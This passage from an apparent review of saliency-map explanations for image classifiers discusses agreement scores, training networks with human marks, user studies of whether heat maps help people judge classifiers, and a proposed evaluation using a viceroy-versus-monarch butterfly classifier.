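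The similarity figures are weaker evidence than they appear. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same measures to invented maps in a simple test with drawn shapes. Perfect maps had a similarity of 1.000 to the ideal map for the spurious feature, but maps of pure noise had 0.965. Part of the 0.56 similarity in the false alarm may likewise reflect something other than attention to the tag, such as large dark areas in both maps.

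Cardozo and colleagues propose a different measure. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted feature and 100 that didn't, then trained another program to tell from a single heat map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from networks not used in its training, the program was right 80% of the time when the feature was a square and 83% when it was a stripe, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 84% of the time even for pictures from the affected class that didn't contain the square. So the maps contain information about an unsuspected feature, though often in a form that people can't see. Because the method needs many networks with known faults, it can be used to study saliency maps but not to check a single classifier.

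The two studies' results are compatible because their designs differ in three ways. All of Bang and colleagues' test pictures contained the coloured square, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' hardest condition used pictures without the spurious feature. Bang and colleagues also had the good evidence marked, so a program could flag anything outside the marks without being told what to look for. They averaged over a whole test set and had a sound network for comparison, while Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to judge the maps by eye.

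This suggests scoring agreement on held-out images from the same source as the training images, since they are likely to contain any spurious features the classifier could have learned. Images from a new hospital may lack the old hospital's tag, in which case the maps can't show that the classifier relies on it. The new images are still useful for measuring accuracy, which should drop if the classifier depended on the tag.

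### A bad reason inside the marked region

Agreement scores can only expose a spurious feature that lies outside the human marks. CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes, contains one that lies inside them. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes the first class as images that contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) reports that an ordinary convolutional network had particular difficulty with this class. A person asked to mark the evidence would mark the cube and the cylinder, and the saliency map of a network that relied on the cube's grey colour could match those marks very well.

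The same could happen with the viceroy. Suppose the viceroys in the training set were old museum specimens whose orange had faded, and the classifier learned to recognise the faded orange. Its coarse map might still be brightest on the hindwing and agree with the expert's line. To find out, researchers could brighten the orange without changing the line, then erase the line in the original photo. If only the first change turns the label into "monarch", the classifier was relying on the colour, and its map matched the expert's line only because the two features are in the same place.

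Large marks make a match even less informative. For all three smile classifiers, the map's highest point was on the skin in more than 99% of the pictures, because skin covers most of the face. If the map is faithful, a match is good evidence that the classifier didn't rely mainly on the background, and a match with smaller marks rules out more alternatives.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ordinary training rewards correct labels and leaves the choice of reason open, so some researchers add a reward for agreement with human marks. Ross and colleagues introduced an early version for neural networks. Their training minimises

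L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log P_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_i (A_ni × ∂/∂x_ni Σ_k log P_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j².

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In it, y_nk is 1 if k is the correct label of image n and 0 otherwise, and P_nk is the network's probability for that label. In the second term, A_ni is 1 if someone has marked pixel i as irrelevant, so this term penalizes any gradient there. The third term keeps the weights θ small. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size.

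With only two labels, the derivative in the second term works out as

(P_monarch − P_viceroy) × (∂S_viceroy/∂x_i − ∂S_monarch/∂x_i).

This is the contrastive map multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. The penalty is therefore strongest on images the network is confident about, and is zero when both labels are equally probable.

Ross and colleagues penalised gradients in irrelevant places but did not reward them in relevant ones. A confident network can have small gradients even on the features it uses, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

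One test of the penalty used pictures of digits with a grey patch in a random corner. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without the penalty was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test pictures. When the penalty covered the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on normal digits.

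This requires knowing where the patches are. When nobody knows, Ross and colleagues train one network, mark the places where its gradients are largest as irrelevant, and train a second network that has to avoid them. They repeat this to get several networks that classify for different reasons, and let an expert choose among them. On the digits with patches, one repetition was enough to restore the accuracy.

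### The neural harmonizer

Linsley and colleagues had already used ClickMe maps in training in 2018. They reported that this raised the share of variation in the human maps that their network's attention explained from 63% to 88%, and improved accuracy as well. The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced with their 84-network comparison, works with any network that has gradients. Its loss is

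L = λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(D_i(g))⁺ − z(D_i(h))⁺‖ + L_class + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j².

Here g is the network's gradient map and h is the ClickMe map of the same photograph. The parts of the formula work as follows:

- **D_i** produces copies of a map at several levels of detail, each more blurred and smaller than the last.
- **z** subtracts the map's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the overall strength of the map no longer matters.
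- **The plus sign** sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the pixels that are above average.
- **L_class** is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the last term keeps the weights small.

Suppose a network's map has the four values 0, 0, 1 and 3, while the players' map has 0, 0, 3 and 1. After z-scoring and setting negative values to zero, the maps become 0, 0, 0, 1.63 and 0, 0, 1.63, 0, and the distance between them is 2.31. If the next level averages neighbouring pairs, both original maps become 0 and 2, and the distance is zero. The network is therefore penalized less for highlighting the pixel next to the right one than for highlighting the wrong side of the picture, which is useful because ClickMe players paint with a broad brush.

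Fel and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet this way, computing the first term only for photographs with a ClickMe map. On photographs held out from training, a vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling (a correlation of about 0.48), and its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but hardly any accuracy. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet50 reached their published accuracy under the same training recipe without the human maps. They mention no such check for the transformer, so the training recipe may account for some of its 4% gain.

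The trained networks also came closer to people in the timed experiment with partly hidden animals and vehicles. This is the most convincing result, because the experiment involved no saliency map from the network and was not used in training.

### Whether the marks themselves matter

A penalty can improve a network simply by making the training images harder to memorise. To separate this effect from the effect of the marks' content, researchers need a control in which the marks are wrong.

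*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports such controls for networks that answer questions about pictures. An ordinary network answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly. Training it with human importance maps raised this to 48.2%. Training with reversed maps, so that the network had to rely on the irrelevant regions, gave 48.0%, and training with random maps gave 48.1%. A second training method showed the same pattern.

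The test deliberately had a different mix of answers from the training questions, so anything that made the network guess less from the question would help. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. The effect may be smaller for image classifiers, which have no questions to guess from. The human maps made the networks somewhat more likely to rely on the right region, but about 70% of the correct answers still depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones.

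*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) included a shuffled control for classifiers. It trained the attention weights of a vision transformer on the gaze maps in SALICON, and trained a copy on the same maps assigned to the wrong pictures. The network with the correct maps agreed better with people's gaze than the copy did on all five measures, so the content of the maps affected where the attention went. But the spread of attention, measured by its entropy, fell only slightly, from 15.42 to 15.38 bits, compared with 14.99 for people. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed level.

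The same procedure failed on ResNet50. Its correlation with gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The study suggests that a transformer's attention can change without disturbing what the rest of the network has learned, while a convolutional network has no separate attention component to change.

Human marks are expensive, and some recent work replaces them. *Learning to Look* (2025) uses a vision-language model to produce reference maps. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that such maps are too imprecise, and they instead use the outlines that come with many datasets. They add λ(β − α) to the loss, where α is the average Grad-CAM value inside the outline and β is the average outside it. For the 4 by 4 viceroy grid and the expert's row, α is 0.55 and β is 0.17. A network can lower this penalty by highlighting the whole marked area, even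 if one part of it would be enough to identify the label.

Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on each of three datasets: pet breeds, flower species and breast ultrasound images. Training on outlines gave higher accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 12 percentage points. They then compared training on outlines with training on regions supplied by a vision-language model. The networks trained on outlines agreed far more closely with those outlines, with an IoU on the pets of 67% to 80%, against 3% to 5% for the networks trained on the model's regions, but they were more accurate in only half of the combinations.

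In this comparison, good marks strongly affected where the maps pointed but had little additional effect on accuracy. This has a similar implication to a random-mark control, although the comparison wasn't one. The neural harmonizer study compares networks trained with and without human maps, so it can't show whether shuffled maps would also have raised accuracy.

### Robustness to new kinds of image

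Training on human marks should help most when a spurious feature lies outside the marks and later disappears or changes. The penalty worked in one such case, the digits with grey patches. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built another, in which a network had to tell one cross from two. During training, a small box in a bottom corner indicated the answer, but in the test images the box changed sides. An ordinary network learned to use the box and ranked the classes in exactly the wrong order. Networks trained with marks around the crosses did much better, and those with better maps tended to have better test results.

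The link between accuracy and how well a network's maps agree with people's marks disappeared on real medical images. Viviano and colleagues assembled X-ray tasks in which a disease was correlated with the hospital or the viewing angle in the training images, and changed that correlation in the test images. Training with experts' marks improved test accuracy, but the networks whose maps agreed best with the marks were not reliably the most accurate. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor performance may not always be in a particular part of the image. A scanner can change the contrast of the entire image, including the part a doctor would mark, and a penalty on the background doesn't correct for that change.

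More recent results are mixed too. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) trained two-class classifiers using the difference between their two class maps, a contrastive map. With human annotations, a standard measure of how well the network separated real from synthetic faces rose from 0.602 to 0.651. The method didn't help on the other tests of generalisation or on images like those in training. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, accuracy was unchanged on images with added noise, fog and other distortions, and on ObjectNet, a collection unlike the training photographs. The statistical evidence favoured no difference by at least 89 to 1.

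The strength of the penalty also matters. In *GazeAct* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, a light penalty based on human gaze raised the score for placing a cup on a plate from 39 to 64. A penalty 10,000 times as strong lowered it to 24. Forcing a close match can evidently remove information that the network needs.

### What a match is worth after training

A saliency map is weaker evidence of what a network relies on if it was used in training, because training may have changed the map without changing the network's reasons. Suppose that a white label appears in the corner of some photographs and is correlated with the class "viceroy". Its brightness t is 2 where it is present and 0 where it is absent. One network adds t/2 to the viceroy score, and another adds min(t, 1). Both add 1 point if the label is present and 0 otherwise, so they give identical scores to every photograph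 in the collection. But where the label is present, the gradient is 0.5 in the first network and 0 in the second. A penalty on the gradient could turn the first network into the second, which would remove the label from the map even though the classifier still used it.

Pasting the white label into other photographs would still show that both networks rely on it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would also show this, since they attribute 1 point to the label in each case. It therefore makes sense to check a network trained on one kind of map with edited images and a different kind of map.

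The harmonized transformer shows why the second check is useful. Its gradient maps became much more like the ClickMe maps, but the correlation between its attention rollout and the ClickMe maps barely changed, going from 0.393 to 0.38. Fel and colleagues conclude that the training changed how the network uses visual information, not where its attention goes. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* trained on attention rollout instead, and the rollout changed while accuracy stayed the same. In each study, the map that clearly changed was the one the training targeted.

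Hundal and colleagues tested faithfulness after training. When they blacked out the highlighted pixels first, the network's confidence fell faster for networks trained on outlines than for those trained on the vision-language model's regions, with an area under the curve 39% lower. This is encouraging, but as with guided backpropagation, a map can do well on such a test just by covering the object. That may have happened here, because one of the comparison networks identified 94% of the pets correctly although its maps had an IoU of only 5% with the animals. It is hard to see how a network could use the background to tell 37 breeds apart, so those maps were probably poor guides to what it used. Training on outlines may therefore have corrected the maps more than it changed what the network used to identify the pets.

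People can also exploit this gap deliberately. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) describe how to manipulate a network to make saliency methods produce misleading maps. A company could in principle adjust a classifier until its maps looked right to an inspector, with little change in its labels. An inspector who receives only the maps can't rule this out. Being able to submit edited images would at least let the inspector measure what the classifier responds to.

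Viviano and colleagues offer a way to use human marks without training on the map. Their method, ActDiff, makes a copy x′ of each image in which the pixels outside the marks are shuffled, and minimises

L = L_class + λ ‖o(x) − o(x′)‖,

where o is the activity of one of the network's later layers. The network has to respond to the full image almost as it does to the copy, which discourages it from using the background. It learned to count the crosses despite the misleading box. Since the loss contains no saliency map, a map made after training remains a separate check on whether the method worked.

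## Testing whether a map helps people judge the classifier

Suppose a volunteer at a nature reserve uses a classifier to check reported sightings of viceroy butterflies. A saliency map should help the volunteer notice when the classifier is wrong. Faithfulness tests and agreement scores don't measure this, because they don't require anyone to use the map. The direct test is to give the map to only some people and compare how well the two groups spot the classifier's errors. Researchers seldom run it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found that 128, or 0.7%, included any evaluation with people. The keyword search may have missed some, but even several times as many would be a small share.

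### What to ask people to do

In a prediction task, participants say what the classifier will answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, people predict the answer for a given picture. In counterfactual simulation, they see a picture with the classifier's answer and the explanation, then predict the answer for an altered copy, such as the viceroy without its black line.

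Predicting a classifier's label is a different task from identifying the animal in the picture. If the classifier labels a viceroy butterfly a monarch, a participant who answers "monarch" has given the correct prediction but the wrong species. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study with bird pictures, therefore scores prediction and identification separately.

In an error-spotting task, participants see a picture and the classifier's label and judge whether the label is right. In a decision task, they give their own answer with the classifier's help, and researchers measure how accurate the person and the classifier are together. The two tasks are the same when the only decision is whether to accept the label. Researchers can also ask people to rate a map, for instance by how much they trust it.

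It matters whether people can see the map during the test. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heat maps of photographs with at least two objects and chose which object the model was focusing on. This checks whether a map singles out its target class, but people can do it without learning anything about how the model recognises the object. Even a useless map could get a perfect result. If software drew a dot in the left corner for "viceroy" and in the right corner for "monarch", people would soon predict every answer.

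### Predicting the answer for a new picture

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by showing maps only for example pictures. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each new picture, they could study 12 similar examples along with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw relevance propagation maps of the examples, and half saw the network's scores, giving four groups that saw maps only, scores only, both or neither.

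Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra picture out of 14. The scores made no significant difference. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time.

People did well when the network correctly found the animal (79.4%) but worse than chance when it reported an animal that wasn't there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for these two kinds of mistake, apparently for the group with maps alone. If so, nearly all of the maps' benefit came from pictures the network got wrong.

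The maps had a much larger effect on what people wrote when asked which features the network was sensitive to. Parts that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the features people named with maps and 54.6% without. The rest were general properties such as colour, background and image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues did not check the lists against the network, so the difference shows that the maps directed people's attention but not whether people found the right features. The maps may have distracted them from contrast and lighting, which can affect a classifier but have no single location in the image.

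Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found larger benefits in some cases. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new ones without any map, and repeated this twice with more pictures. Some saw saliency maps while studying, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of visually conspicuous spots, made without the classifier. The measure of usefulness after K examples is

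Utility_K = accuracy after studying with maps / accuracy after studying without maps.

In the three rounds of one experiment, people correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers with Grad-CAM, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without maps. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34. The table gives this average for each type of map and each pair of categories, with an asterisk where the group with maps did significantly better than the group without them.

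| Maps during study | Huskies and wolves | Two plant families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous spots (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The maps helped people discover that the husky classifier relied on a spurious feature, the background of snow or grass. They also helped with the leaves, which people couldn't tell apart by their outline, but not with the foxes, a pair that the network often confused. The best method differed between tasks, so a single ranking of methods by usefulness would be misleading.

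Colin and colleagues suggest a reason close to Rudin's objection, that maps show people where to look but not what to look for. Snow is easy to tell from grass, but the ears of two foxes look much alike. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more similar. They tested only three pairs of categories, which differ in many other ways, so the hypothesis is plausible but not established. A map could help the volunteer notice that a classifier relied on willow leaves. But if the hypothesis is right, highlighting a viceroy's hindwing, which looks very like a monarch's, might not show a novice how to tell the two apart. Labelled arrows, which researchers have tried with birdwatchers and students, can name the feature as well as point to it.

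### Noticing when the classifier is wrong

A person who accepts or rejects labels can make two kinds of mistake, and overall accuracy combines them:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the share of labels that are right, a is the share of right labels that the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong labels that the person rejects.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured a and r in a series of experiments with 950 online participants. They showed participants photographs of birds with Grad-CAM maps and asked whether the classifier's prediction seemed right. They hid the species names so that people had to rely on the maps. Participants believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so a was 0.724 and r was 0.328. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, their accuracy would be 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. If the classifier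 were right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 68.4%, well below the 90% they would get by accepting every prediction.

The maps did little to help people notice wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when these are wrong, but the study can't establish that the maps created this trust, because it had no group without maps. With the names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to base its judgments on.

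In another task, participants saw maps for four candidate species and chose the species they thought was correct. They were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For the images the classifier got wrong, participants did better when asked which species it had chosen, answering correctly 53.6% of the time.

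Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without maps. Their 320 participants decided whether to accept a network's labels. Of these, 161 judged labels for ImageNet photographs and 159 judged labels for dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the label. One group saw only these, and each other group had one additional aid. The table shows the average accuracy.

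| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation, a covering method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs with the same label | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, and no kind of map was significantly better than another. On the dog images, people were significantly less accurate with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with confidence alone, while Grad-CAM made no significant difference.

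A third of these pictures were adversarial: Nguyen and colleagues had altered them almost imperceptibly to mislead the network. They also chose equal numbers of easy, medium and hard pictures. To estimate performance in ordinary use, they left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each level of difficulty occurs. On ImageNet, people shown only the network's confidence reached 84.8% accuracy, and those shown maps reached up to 88.8%. A simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence reached 80.8%. So maps seemed to help with ordinary photographs. However, people shown the map of the main object, which contains no information about the network, also beat the rule by at least 6 points. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than insight into the network. For example, people with the object map rejected labels more often, which helps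 whenever the label is wrong.

For ordinary photographs of dogs, the confidence rule scored 81.1%. People scored lower when shown the confidence alone or any kind of map, but reached 82.9% when shown similar training photographs. On the altered dog pictures, any explanation tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes. The maps marked a broad part of the body, and the similar photographs showed a breed that a layperson couldn't tell from the correct one. The volunteer would face the same problem if the classifier labeled a viceroy as a monarch and the explanation was three photographs of monarchs.

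Familiarity with saliency maps does not guarantee accurate judgments either. In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a wider review, reports that user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance, and that explaining individual predictions was not significantly better than showing confidence scores. The review covers many kinds of explanation and data, so it is only indirect evidence about saliency maps.

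### Learning species from heat maps

A map can also help teach people the distinction itself. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) taught online learners to identify five butterfly species, including three orange relatives (the viceroy, the monarch and the queen). Learners named the species in 20 photographs and were told the right answer after each one. Some also saw a network's heat map flash on and off over the photograph every half second. One published example highlights the viceroy's black band. Everyone then identified the species in 20 new photographs without help.

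| Training | Butterflies | Eye scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random pictures, labels and maps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Pictures chosen by the full teaching method, labels and maps | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

The maps raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points on the eye scans and the characters, but by only 2 points on the butterflies. With about 40 learners in each group, a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Many learners still confused the three similar species at the end. Mac Aodha and colleagues suggest that butterflies may need longer training. They also note that the eye scans were well aligned and had little distracting background, so the maps could mark the signs of disease more precisely.

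This experiment tested whether people learned the correct labels, not whether they could judge the network. A map that taught people to recognise viceroys might still help the volunteer, who could then check the classifier's answer independently.

### Recognising a picture from the highlighted part

*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) tested the content of the maps more directly. The researchers blacked out all but the 5% of each photograph that ranked highest by people's gaze, people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI. In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people saw a word such as "lighthouse" and then a fragment, and decided whether they matched. When the word was wrong, it always named a similar category, such as "windmill". The network that the saliency maps explained also classified the fragments, choosing among 365 labels.

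| Source of the fragment | People's errors, objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | People's errors, landscapes | Right label among the network's top five, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

Grad-CAM's fragments of objects were hard to recognise because they often left out important parts, such as the top of a lighthouse, but its fragments of indoor scenes were as good as those people had chosen. XRAI did well on objects but badly on rooms, where it often selected chair seats and dark computer screens. Because both methods explained the same network, poor fragments from one method alone don't show that the network uses parts that mean little to people.

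The network classified objects better from the regions people had drawn than from those in its own saliency maps, so the maps may have missed evidence that the network could use. The black surroundings complicate this interpretation because they were unfamiliar to the network. The network also did poorly with the gaze fragments, even though they showed much the same content as the drawn regions. This may be because the fragments were scattered blobs with sharp edges.

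The experiment had no group without explanations, since that group would have seen the whole photograph and found the task easy. It compares how recognisable the selected regions are, but it can't show whether a map helps people judge the classifier.

### Why ratings are the weakest evidence

Ratings of saliency maps are quick to collect and still common. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps on statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating here is desirable only if the classification is right, and the students could agree with the statement without showing that they understood the model.

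Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, collected ratings from participants and also tested how well the same people could judge the network. Nearly 170 participants, mostly graduates in computing, each saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet categories, they studied three photographs with maps, estimated the network's accuracy on the category, and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

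The estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Grad-CAM was significantly better than the other two. The participants nevertheless reported about the same trust and satisfaction with all three methods, even though guided backpropagation's maps hardly change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Their predictions for individual photographs were wrong 37% to 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No group made predictions without maps, so it is unclear whether any of the methods helped. Grad-CAM may have had an advantage because its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while those from guided backpropagation had no photograph behind them.

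People also tend to overestimate what they have understood. In the *HIVE* experiments, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and at 3.5 once they had seen their results. Several had expected to do better, and none reported doing better than expected. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Since the maps had barely helped them find errors, preferring a model with explanations could lead people to choose a worse classifier.

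Ratings aren't always misleading. In *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 32 people rated how well each fragment depicted its label, and the ratings closely followed the errors and response times. But these people could see what they were judging, and how a classifier reaches its answers isn't visible in the same way. People's confidence in their own answers can also be somewhat informative. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale for right answers and 2.32 for wrong ones.

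### Whether agreement scores predict usefulness

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether maps that agree more with people's marks are also more helpful, in which case researchers could use agreement scores in place of these experiments. They compared each map's agreement with the object's box to the accuracy of the people who had used that map. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game, so each score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on the dog images and for extremal perturbation on both image sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

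These figures probably understate the relationship. Only about two participants saw each combination of picture and map, so the accuracy for a single picture is very noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The comparison also covered only correctly classified pictures, so it tested whether maps with high agreement led people to accept right labels, but not whether they helped people catch wrong ones. Kim and colleagues considered both correct and incorrect predictions and found almost no correlation between agreement with the boxes and participants' confidence in the prediction.

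Kares and colleagues found that with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, people estimated the network's accuracy better in categories where more of the saliency fell inside the object's box. The link was not significant for LIME. In their model, an increase in the share inside the box from 0.4 to 0.5 goes with a 1.4-point smaller error for Grad-CAM. But the link comes from just 12 categories and was one of 21 relationships they tested, several of which were the opposite of what they expected.

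All three studies used boxes around whole objects, which don't single out the features that distinguish similar categories. Agreement with a line an expert drew on the hindwing might better predict a map's usefulness. Finding a classifier's faults would still require testing the maps with people, because a faithful map of the husky classifier would highlight the background and agree poorly with anyone who marked the dog.

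Measuring a map's faithfulness is no substitute for testing whether it helps people. Colin and colleagues found that maps with better deletion scores, a measure of faithfulness, were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. A map can reflect the classifier accurately and still be too complicated for people to learn from.

### A test for the viceroy classifier

For the volunteers at the nature reserve, a test could combine the strengths of these experiments:

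1. **Train two classifiers with a known difference.** One relies on the black line and the other on willow leaves. Confirm this by editing photographs, and make sure that both are about equally accurate on ordinary ones.
2. **Assign each volunteer to one classifier and one aid.** Everyone sees the photograph, the label and the confidence. The groups additionally get nothing, an ordinary map, a contrastive map against "monarch", a map of conspicuous spots made without the classifier, or similar training photographs of both species.
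3. **Let them learn, then remove the aid.** Volunteers study examples with the classifier's answers, predict its answers for new photographs, and get feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, found only ten studies that gave feedback during the main task. The final predictions should be for photographs without maps, half of which the classifier gets wrong.
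4. **Include edited photographs.** Erase the line in some and paste a willow leaf into others. Volunteers who understand their classifier will expect only one of these changes to affect its answer.
5. **Test acceptance separately.** With the aid visible again, volunteers accept or reject labels. Report a and r as well as overall accuracy, and compare the result with a simple confidence rule.
6. **Score the maps against the expert's line.** At least 20 people should judge each photograph, and the comparison should include both right and wrong labels.
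7. **Ask for ratings last**, and treat them as a record of what people like.

The number of volunteers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups, a common estimate is

n = 15.7 × s² / d²,

where n is the number of people per group, s is the standard deviation of their scores and d is the difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. In the cat and horse study, s was about 11 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would then take 76 people per group, and a difference of 2 points would take 475. Giving each person more photographs would reduce s and therefore the number of people needed. Language models are a cheaper stand-in for volunteers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation, in which case their success reveals nothing about the map.

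The group shown the conspicuous spots is needed to interpret the result. If volunteers with the contrastive map do better than those with no aid but no better than those with the conspicuous spots, the benefit probably came from looking at the photograph more carefully.

An increase in volunteers' overall accuracy can also hide a harmful effect. Suppose that 90% of the classifier's labels are right, and that volunteers without a map accept 80% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 78%. If a map raises these acceptance rates to 90% and 60%, their accuracy rises to 85%, but they also accept 50% more wrong labels.

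## Showing what it was about the region that counted

A saliency map may show a volunteer that a classifier used the hindwing, but not whether it used the black line, the orange or the veins. Even a perfectly faithful map can't show this, because classifiers that follow different rules can have exactly the same map.

### Different rules, identical maps

Two invented classifiers always give "monarch" a score of 1. Classifier A gives "viceroy" 4 points if the hindwing is orange, while classifier B gives it 4 points if a black line crosses the hindwing. The photograph of the viceroy meets both conditions. Covering the hindwing with a grey patch lowers the viceroy score from 4 to 0 in both classifiers, and covering anything else has no effect. Both occlusion maps therefore have a value of 4 on the hindwing and 0 elsewhere. The contrastive maps are also identical, since the monarch score never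 changes.

A monarch's hindwing is orange but lacks the viceroy's dark line. Given a photograph of a monarch, A gives "viceroy" 4 points and gets the label wrong, while B gives it 0 and gets the label right. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the two maps of the viceroy. A smaller patch would distinguish A from B, because the orange extends beyond the line. It might not distinguish B from a classifier that responds to the line's curve instead of its darkness, since both would use the same pixels.

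Maps can also hide how a classifier combines its evidence. Let f be 1 if the viceroy's pattern is visible on the forewing and 0 if it isn't, and let h be the same for the hindwing. One rule needs both wings, and the other averages them:

S_both = 4 × f × h

S_average = 4 × (f + h) / 2

| Pattern visible on | Rule that needs both wings | Rule that averages them |
|---|---|---|
| Both wings | 4 | 4 |
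| Forewing only | 0 | 2 |
| Hindwing only | 0 | 2 |
| Neither wing | 0 | 0 |

Covering either wing of the complete viceroy lowers the score by 4 points under the first rule and by 2 under the second. Software that rescales every map to a maximum of 1 removes this difference, because it draws both wings at full strength in both cases. Integrated gradients also removes it, even without rescaling. Along the path from a baseline of f = h = 0, f and h both equal α, so the gradient for the forewing is 4α under the first rule and 2 under the second. The average of 4α along the path is also 2, so each wing gets 2 points under both rules.

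If a leaf hides the forewing, "viceroy" still gets 2 points under the averaging rule and beats "monarch", which gets 1. Under the other rule, "viceroy" gets 0 and loses. The table distinguishes the two rules because it includes every combination of visible wings. Testing every combination takes four runs of the classifier for two regions, but more than a million for twenty.

### When the location is enough

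In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin illustrated the objection to saliency maps with a photograph of a Siberian husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin criticises showing only the map for the correct label, because a reader who never sees the flute map will find the husky map convincing. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the complaint that the maps "do not explain how the pixels are used".

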